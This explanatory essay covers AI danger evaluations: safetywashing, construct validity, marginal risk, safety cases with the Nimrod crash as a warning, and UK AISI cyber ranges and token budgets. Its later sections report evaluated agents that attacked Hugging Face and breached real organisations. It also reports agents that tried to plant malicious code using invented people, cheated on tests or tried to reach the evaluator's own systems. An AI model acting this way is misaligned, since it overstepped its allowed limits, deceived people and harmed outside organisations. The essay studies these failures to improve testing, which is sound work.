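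This criticism does not apply to tests for dangerous knowledge. A more capable model gets a worse safety result on WMDP, so nobody can present a gain in ability as a gain in safety, and Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests are not prone to safetywashing. Their argument therefore casts more doubt on a system card's pages on honesty and ethics than on its pages on weapons.

### Terms borrowed from safety engineering

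Khlaaf and Myers West wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* for the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, in April 2025. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering, an older discipline, while replacing its methods with looser ones. They are mainly concerned with military use, but their argument also applies to civilian testing.

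In safety engineering, society first decides, through elected representatives and regulators, how much risk it will tolerate. Engineers express that decision as a number and then show that a particular system meets it. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Under the strictest of four levels commonly used for protective equipment, a device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

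AI developers chose their own thresholds, and these contain no such figures. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how some terms have been borrowed from other fields. A safety case should show that a system meets a target that society has already set, but Google DeepMind's framework described using one to set the target. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West also contrast general benchmarks with aviation, where a regulator certifies a specific design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and has no test for vehicles in general.

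Their point about who decides is hard to dismiss, and Anthropic partly shares it. But the numbers they want are difficult to supply. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks. Attackers also look for weak points rather than striking at random.

Khlaaf and Myers West think developers test too loosely, but they also call many claims about AI's capabilities unsubstantiated and fears of human extinction speculative. They think companies use such claims to rush unreliable systems into service. On that point they agree with critics who think tests make models look more dangerous than they are.

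### How tests could exaggerate danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much danger a model adds to what already exists. This marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. They wrote about open models, which anyone can download and modify, but the question applies to any model. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already have good templates and email filters already stop most of the messages.

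Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on society's defences. Suppose a model raises the number of people who can mount a certain attack from 20 to 40, and each tries once. If existing defences stop 95% of attacks, one more attack succeeds. If they stop none, 20 more succeed. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the proceedings of a 2024 meeting, sets out the framework's six steps. The assessor first specifies the threat, then establishes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Next, the assessor gives evidence of the risk the model adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

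When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. The framework also helped them explain why the risk was low in some cases. As with capability tests, though, missing evidence is not a sign of safety. Their judgement of the evidence also dates from early 2024, when developers still ruled out the possibility that their models could meaningfully help novices, so it is now more out of date than the framework.

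Present tests may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

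One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model that does well on them may still fail with larger numbers. Similarly, a model may answer tidy questions about a dangerous procedure but be little help when the procedure goes wrong.

The review is limited as evidence about danger tests because it excluded tests that companies released without peer review, a group that includes many of the tests in system cards. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, so its overall pattern is more reliable than its exact percentages.

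*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) offers a way to check validity from the scores themselves. It models a score as an underlying ability plus error particular to the test. Tests of the same ability should then agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). The weapons quizzes that Ren and colleagues examined have doubtful discriminant validity. Scores on the biology, chemistry and hacking quizzes all followed general ability closely, with correlations between −81% and −88%, so they may mainly have reflected how much each model knew about everything. This weakens the claim that a biology score measures a specifically biological danger, though the knowledge could still be harmful.

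A test can pass the check for safetywashing and still lack validity. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Their examples include MACHIAVELLI, on which scores do not rise with general ability. In one scenario they constructed, a short text tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to piece this together from chat messages, emails and files, most of them irrelevant, and could then act over many steps, so the model's answer may not predict what it would do as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and the error could go in either direction, since a model might sound dangerous but behave well, or the reverse.

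In 2026, the argument about validity has active supporters, but they do not use it to claim that the danger is small. The paper on open-world evaluations described earlier comes closest, but it warns that tests can understate capabilities as well as overstate them. Developers' own reports have made it harder to argue that tests exaggerate the danger in general. It is still plausible that a particular quiz score overstates what a particular attacker could do.

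### The missing link to harm, and the developers' replies

The two groups of critics want much the same document. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind a pass, and the last step of the marginal-risk framework is to state the assumptions behind an estimate of danger. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls such a document a "Validity Case". It would have to support the claim made from a test, limit reliance on the test to what the evidence supports, and give others a way to challenge and correct it. A completed checklist would not be enough, because it can record that a test took place without showing that the test is relevant to the claim.

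Deep Research scored 70% on hacking exercises. A critic worried that the test missed some danger would ask what the system could have done with better tools. A critic who thinks the score exaggerates the danger would ask whether the exercises resemble defended networks and what attackers could already do without the system. A single written argument linking the exercises to a specific attack would have to address both concerns.

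Developers can reply that they don't claim a low score proves safety, and that the Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing already allows for abilities that tests miss. The fixed baselines in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's biological thresholds also take some account of marginal risk. In response to the demand for fixed pass marks, Anthropic says it can't yet name the decisive tests. A developer could add that publishing its full reasoning might alert attackers to threats they had not considered, and Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for this.

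They could also reply that a decision need not wait for a perfect measurement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* accepts that action can be justified before anyone has settled on a single explanation of a result, and ties the evidence required to how severe and reversible the errors would be. This reply is much stronger for a decision to add safeguards than for a decision to leave them out. A company that installs unnecessary filters because of a dubious biology quiz wastes some legitimate researchers' time, but it can remove the filters later. If the quiz instead leads the company to release a dangerous model without filters, it may be unable to undo the harm, and it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

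## The case for audited safety arguments instead of scores

Both groups of critics want a written argument of a kind that is already standard in engineering, called a safety case. Supporters of safety cases hold that a test score is only one piece of evidence, and that reviewers should judge the whole argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the duty on developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

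In July 2026, OpenAI found that its existing evaluations had missed failures in a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw the failures during limited internal use of the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The earlier scores may have been accurate, but they did not cover these failures.

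### How a safety case fits together

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and others adopted the method later.

The developer starts with a claim about one system in one use and divides it into sub-claims that together would make it true. The developer then provides evidence, such as test results or design records, and an argument that connects the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the main claim. The developer also states its assumptions, for example that users cannot switch off the model's filters.

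A defeater is anything that, if true, would undermine part of a safety argument. It may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it. For instance, if a tool was broken during a test, a low score is not good evidence of low ability. The developer should look for defeaters and either answer each one or say that it is unresolved.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The notation has symbols for unfinished branches, so a reviewer can see gaps in the reasoning that a table of scores would not show.

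*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides safety arguments for AI into four categories. The simplest is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Another relies on measures that control what it can do. As models improve, developers can no longer argue inability and have to rely on harder arguments.

### A worked example: help for a novice

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can check this claim until the developer defines its terms and states how the model will be used. "Novice" might mean someone with basic scientific training but no laboratory specialty. "Materially" might mean that the model helps more than textbooks and a search engine would, by more than an agreed amount. The stated use might be the company's monitored chat service over the next six months.

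The developer argues from inability. On every route to a weapon, at least one step stops novices today, and the model is too weak to get them past it. As evidence, the developer offers a quiz on practical biology, on which the model scores 30% and specialists average 60%. (These figures are invented.)

| Sub-claim | What would support it | What the quiz score adds | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
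| 1. The developer knows every route open to a novice and the step that blocks each one | Threat assessments by specialists | Nothing | A route that avoids the blocking step |
| 2. A model that fails the quiz cannot help with the blocking steps | Comparison of quiz results with laboratory trials | Nothing | A useful kind of help that the quiz doesn't cover |
| 3. The model does badly on the quiz | The quiz score | Direct support | Mistakes in the answer key |
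| 4. Testers drew out at least as much ability as a novice could | Tests with better prompts and tools, and without refusals | Nothing by itself | A new prompt that doubles the score |
| 5. All this stays true while the service runs | Security, monitoring and repeat tests | Nothing | Theft of the model, or a new tool that makes it more capable |

The score supports only the third sub-claim, and the argument needs all five. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It could be as high as 90% if the sub-claims could only fail together, or as low as 50% if no two could fail together. A much larger quiz might raise confidence in the third sub-claim to 99%, but the chance that all five hold would rise only to 65%, assuming independence. The main claim could still be true if a sub-claim failed, but the developer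 would not have shown it.

If the model instead matched the specialists, as OpenAI's o3 did on several biology tests, the third sub-claim would be false. The developer could then argue that success on a quiz does not carry over to laboratory work, or accept that the model has the knowledge and argue that safeguards keep novices from using it. The second argument would need evidence, which the quiz does not provide, that the developer's filters catch dangerous requests, that banned users cannot easily return and that nobody can steal the model.

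In this example, Barnett and Thiergart want the developer to publicly justify the assumptions in the first, second and fourth rows. For a high-risk system, development would stop unless those assumptions held with "very high probability", and 59% would not meet that standard. A developer that can't justify them should still run the quiz, but the result would show only how well the model does on that quiz. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the risk is misuse by people, so their rule would not necessarily block this model.

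### What existing AI safety cases leave out

Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the method's record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI researchers also adopt the practices behind it, and they find that researchers mostly have not.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft engineers reduce the chance of harm through choices made throughout an engine's development, and testing it against bird strikes is just one step. Researchers on AI safety cases have concentrated on the finished model, arguing that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover decisions such as filtering weapons-related material out of the training data, or avoiding a design that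 makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Engineers can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, but AI developers, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, do not know what a model can do until they test it. Careful design decisions are therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. They still matter, because a record of what the developer removed from the training data would help a reviewer judge whether a low quiz score reflects missing knowledge or poor elicitation.

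Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In the biology example, this would be like putting the quiz score directly under the main claim and leaving out the other four rows.

They also question how researchers choose which harms to cover. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but safety engineers count any potential source of harm as a hazard, then judge its likelihood and severity. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected harm reaches Clymer's threshold, and who would decide. A narrow definition makes an argument easier to finish, but readers could mistake a case about catastrophes for one about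 safety in general.

None of the work on AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues list had passed formal peer review, which they attribute to how fast the field moves. Their own example safety case covers weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of one model, so it illustrates the structure of a safety case but doesn't show that a developer could complete one.

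### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases during development, as Feakins and colleagues had urged. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

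The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical safeguards in the guidelines that a safety case should cover. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits on this recognition above which further work stops. They should hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions and repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train.

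OpenAI also proposed that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review each case, and that any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

On paper, the vetoes and automatic pauses mean that a failure would change a decision. But the named reviewers all work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in finishing the run, so the proposal includes a written argument but no outside audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Access alone, however, would not let an evaluator stop a run. The guidelines also cover only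 reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, whereas earlier work on AI safety cases focused on release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. An internal advisory group and a board committee may examine those decisions.

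InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders had proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Scores would determine when a company had to make its case, and reviewers would judge safety from that case. But outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and the proposal does not settle how the rule would be enforced.

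### When the safety case is theatre

The main objection to safety cases is that they can also give false assurance. On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), he explained that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, and called the loss "an accident waiting to happen".

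The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and ended about 18 months before the crash, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

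Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports his wider finding that the military's safety-case system had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

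The Nimrod team took it for granted that the aircraft was safe, so a dangerous aircraft could pass almost as easily as a safe one. AI developers are similarly tempted to assume a new model is safe whenever earlier models have caused no disaster. The Nimrod team also had an independent adviser, so bringing in an outsider doesn't guarantee a proper audit.

But Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases could be useful. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his judgment that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. He had the advantage of hindsight, since investigators by then knew what to look for. Haddon-Cave (2017) also recalled that the review had discouraged PowerPoint because it led audiences "to watch rather than think".

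Feakins and colleagues propose several remedies from safety engineering. A developer would keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions it has assigned to deal with them. It would also document the residual risk, the danger that remains after those actions, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. In the biology example, if the developer could not remove every relevant text from its training data, it would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record what could still get through.

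British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop adding precautions when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues propose this principle for handling dangers such as human extinction, whose severity might otherwise count as infinite. It is hard to see how this helps, because no precaution costs too much if the possible harm is infinite, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

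A hazard log also helps only if someone notices the hazard, and the Nimrod team didn't. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities have already rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The government did reject Haddon-Cave's recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases", one of only four it rejected out of his 84, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). But rejecting a new name is weak evidence against having a second team look for defeaters, and such a team might have helped with the Nimrod.

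Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning. He thinks developers should focus on gathering evidence and publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lends some support to Greenblatt's worry, since it became an exercise in confirming what everyone already believed. People writing a risk report are freer to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but that conclusion need not change any decision unless the company has agreed to stop at some level of risk.

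## Cyber: whether scores keep up with what models can do

Cybersecurity is the best area for checking the critics' claim that a low score may reflect the test rather than the model. Evaluators can let a model attack a practice network, but they can't let one help build a real pathogen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run the same cyber tests on many models and published much of what it found, including estimates it later had to raise.

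### From quizzes to simulated networks

Evaluators use four main kinds of cyber test. The easiest to run is a set of questions about computer security, which measures what a model knows rather than what it can do. Ren and colleagues found that scores on one hacking quiz mostly rose with models' general ability.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. No model could solve the hardest ones before April 2025, but about a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of its attempts. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a puzzle that might take a human expert 12 hours. These puzzles mostly test skills in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*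 (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they are also too simple and rarely include the monitoring that a real defender would have.

Other tests use flaws that people have found in real software. They are more realistic but go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones during training, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. These tests also measure only one part of an attack on an organisation, breaking a single program.

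A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack in stages. The best-known range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether it could break in. AISI acknowledges that the ranges also lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. An attack that a security team would notice therefore scores as well as one it would miss.

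A model can do well on one kind of cyber test and badly on another, and a single cyber grade would hide the difference. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to let anyone download. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, as TechInformed reported. But it achieved a full exploit on none of the 41 tasks that required one, while the leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder.

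### Progress on the 32-step range

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the attack scenario The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. No model finished, but the best single run reached 22 steps, which the researchers equated to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI later put the total at 20 hours, so these estimates of expert time are rough.

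The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

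Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes on The Last Ones would still split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time by chance. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that abilities can jump without a new model release, so a scorecard should list the exact version tested, not just the product name.

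### How the computing budget changes the score

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because most models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular, a security company, then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

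Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is a log-linear relationship:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the gain from each doubling. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. If the developer had set an alarm at 20%, the model would pass with the smaller budget and set off the alarm with the larger one. Another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens.

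On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can buy more tokens cheaply and without special skill. In AISI's tests with a 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators spend more because they must repeat many tasks on many models, so they have more reason than an attacker to stop early.

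A fixed token limit also affects hard tasks more than easy ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions, and a week's work billions. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a serious attack. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

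Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue on all software tasks. Larger budgets may help unusually much with hacking because a model can try an exploit, see whether it worked and correct its mistake. For cyber tests, at least, a scorecard should show the success rate at several budgets and whether it was still rising at the largest one, in which case the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

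### Why the cyber time horizon understates ability

AISI also summarises performance on its puzzles as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI sets that rate at 80% and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

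AISI says that its results understate what models can do because of its token limit and simple harness. It keeps the limit so that results remain comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the best model's horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends partly on the token limit that testers choose.

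The 14-hour figure also needs caution, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours and AISI had to extrapolate beyond that. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the lower limit. These tasks are saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish strong models. METR's separate software tasks give a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, which supports the general pace, but the exact length of the newest models' horizons is much less certain.

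### A harder range that fell within months

AISI responded to saturation by building harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has stronger controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection on individual machines. The model's goal is to obtain an administrator's credential, and it has to find its own route because the designers didn't plant one. Building the range took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

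On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved the range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs does not prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about 5% of the time. But success on the range no longer separates the two Astra models, which now differ there only in speed and cost. The median cost per solution was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

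Like the jump in OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025, this change from 0% to 100% success was too abrupt for the success rate to give an early warning. Counting completed stages might have given some warning, but only if the weaker model had made partial progress.

Several features made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. But AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

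The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

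Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows why the lack of defenders in a range matters. The model scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. A range without defenders tests the ability that improved but not the one that barely changed. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the two organisations tested different systems.

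### Why attackers need only one success

A model's average success rate shows how reliable it is, but it can understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one success. If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. At that rate, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance of at least one success is 83%.

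| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 230 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 22 |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

Kimi K3 succeeded once in 10 attempts, a weaker result than Mythos Preview's. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would still have a 90% chance of at least one success. A developer that reported only the average success rate would therefore overstate the gap between the two models for a persistent attacker.

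The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This is often wrong for an average over many tasks. A model might average 30% on ten puzzles because it always solves the same three and never solves the other seven, so more attempts wouldn't raise its score. Evaluators can show whether this is happening by publishing results for each task.

Against a real organisation, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders. Let q be the chance that a failure gets the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

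p / [p + (1 − p)q].

Suppose p is 30%, and take two invented detection rates. If defenders catch half of all failures, the attacker's overall chance of success is 46%. If they catch 90%, it is 32%, barely above the 30% for a single attempt. AISI's early ranges in effect set q to zero, so they show what an attacker could achieve by retrying against a target that never detects failed attempts. Even if defenders stop repeated attacks on one organisation, the attacker can still try another.

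A scorecard should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, the budget for each attempt, and the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts. Irregular proposes adding the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when the budget for each attempt is so small that most end too early. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a rough price for an attack, which threat modelers can compare with what a criminal group or a government could spend.

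### When the tests themselves caused harm

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools to find its maximum ability. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fended off the attack, but that doing so took real effort. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

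At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

AISI had an incident of its own that month, described in its *Incident Report*. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, giving them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One of these runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5, making up about one in five of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting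 harm, but admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and mistakes in the test probably made their behaviour worse. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar earlier case, in which a setup error made a puzzle impossible and a model responded by trying to reach AISI's own testing systems through an outside service. But faulty tasks do not fully explain the July incident, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

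Such behaviour can also inflate scores. According to The Decoder, AISI caught the models it checked trying to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber runs, depending on the model. AISI reads the records of runs by hand before publishing results, but says more capable models may be harder to catch. During the July incident, some agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, although the repeated-attempts formula assumes they are.

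AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since begun adding finer control over internet access, monitoring that can block actions in real time, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing past evaluations and has planned an independent review with METR. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests offline and monitored the models' actions separately.

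Containment makes tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. A model that fails offline might succeed if it could download a tool or look up a manual. Evaluators can partly correct for this by supplying tools and documents in advance, and they should report what they withheld. They have little reason to restore open internet access, because tests become more dangerous as models get better at cyberattacks.

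### Whether range results predict real attacks

AISI accepts that its results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed show that models can sometimes compromise real organisations. But those break-ins happened by accident rather than in a test on a planned sample of targets, so nobody can derive a success rate from them.

AISI could settle part of the question by running the same range with different defences. It has said it will add active defences to its tests, and the next version of Zero Energy will start some runs outside the network and others inside. A model might succeed every time on an unguarded network but only once in 20 attempts against a security team. Its score on the unguarded network would then greatly overstate the danger to organisations with such a team, though it could still be a fair guide for the many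 without one. If the model succeeded almost as often against defenders, their absence would no longer be a good reason to discount range results.

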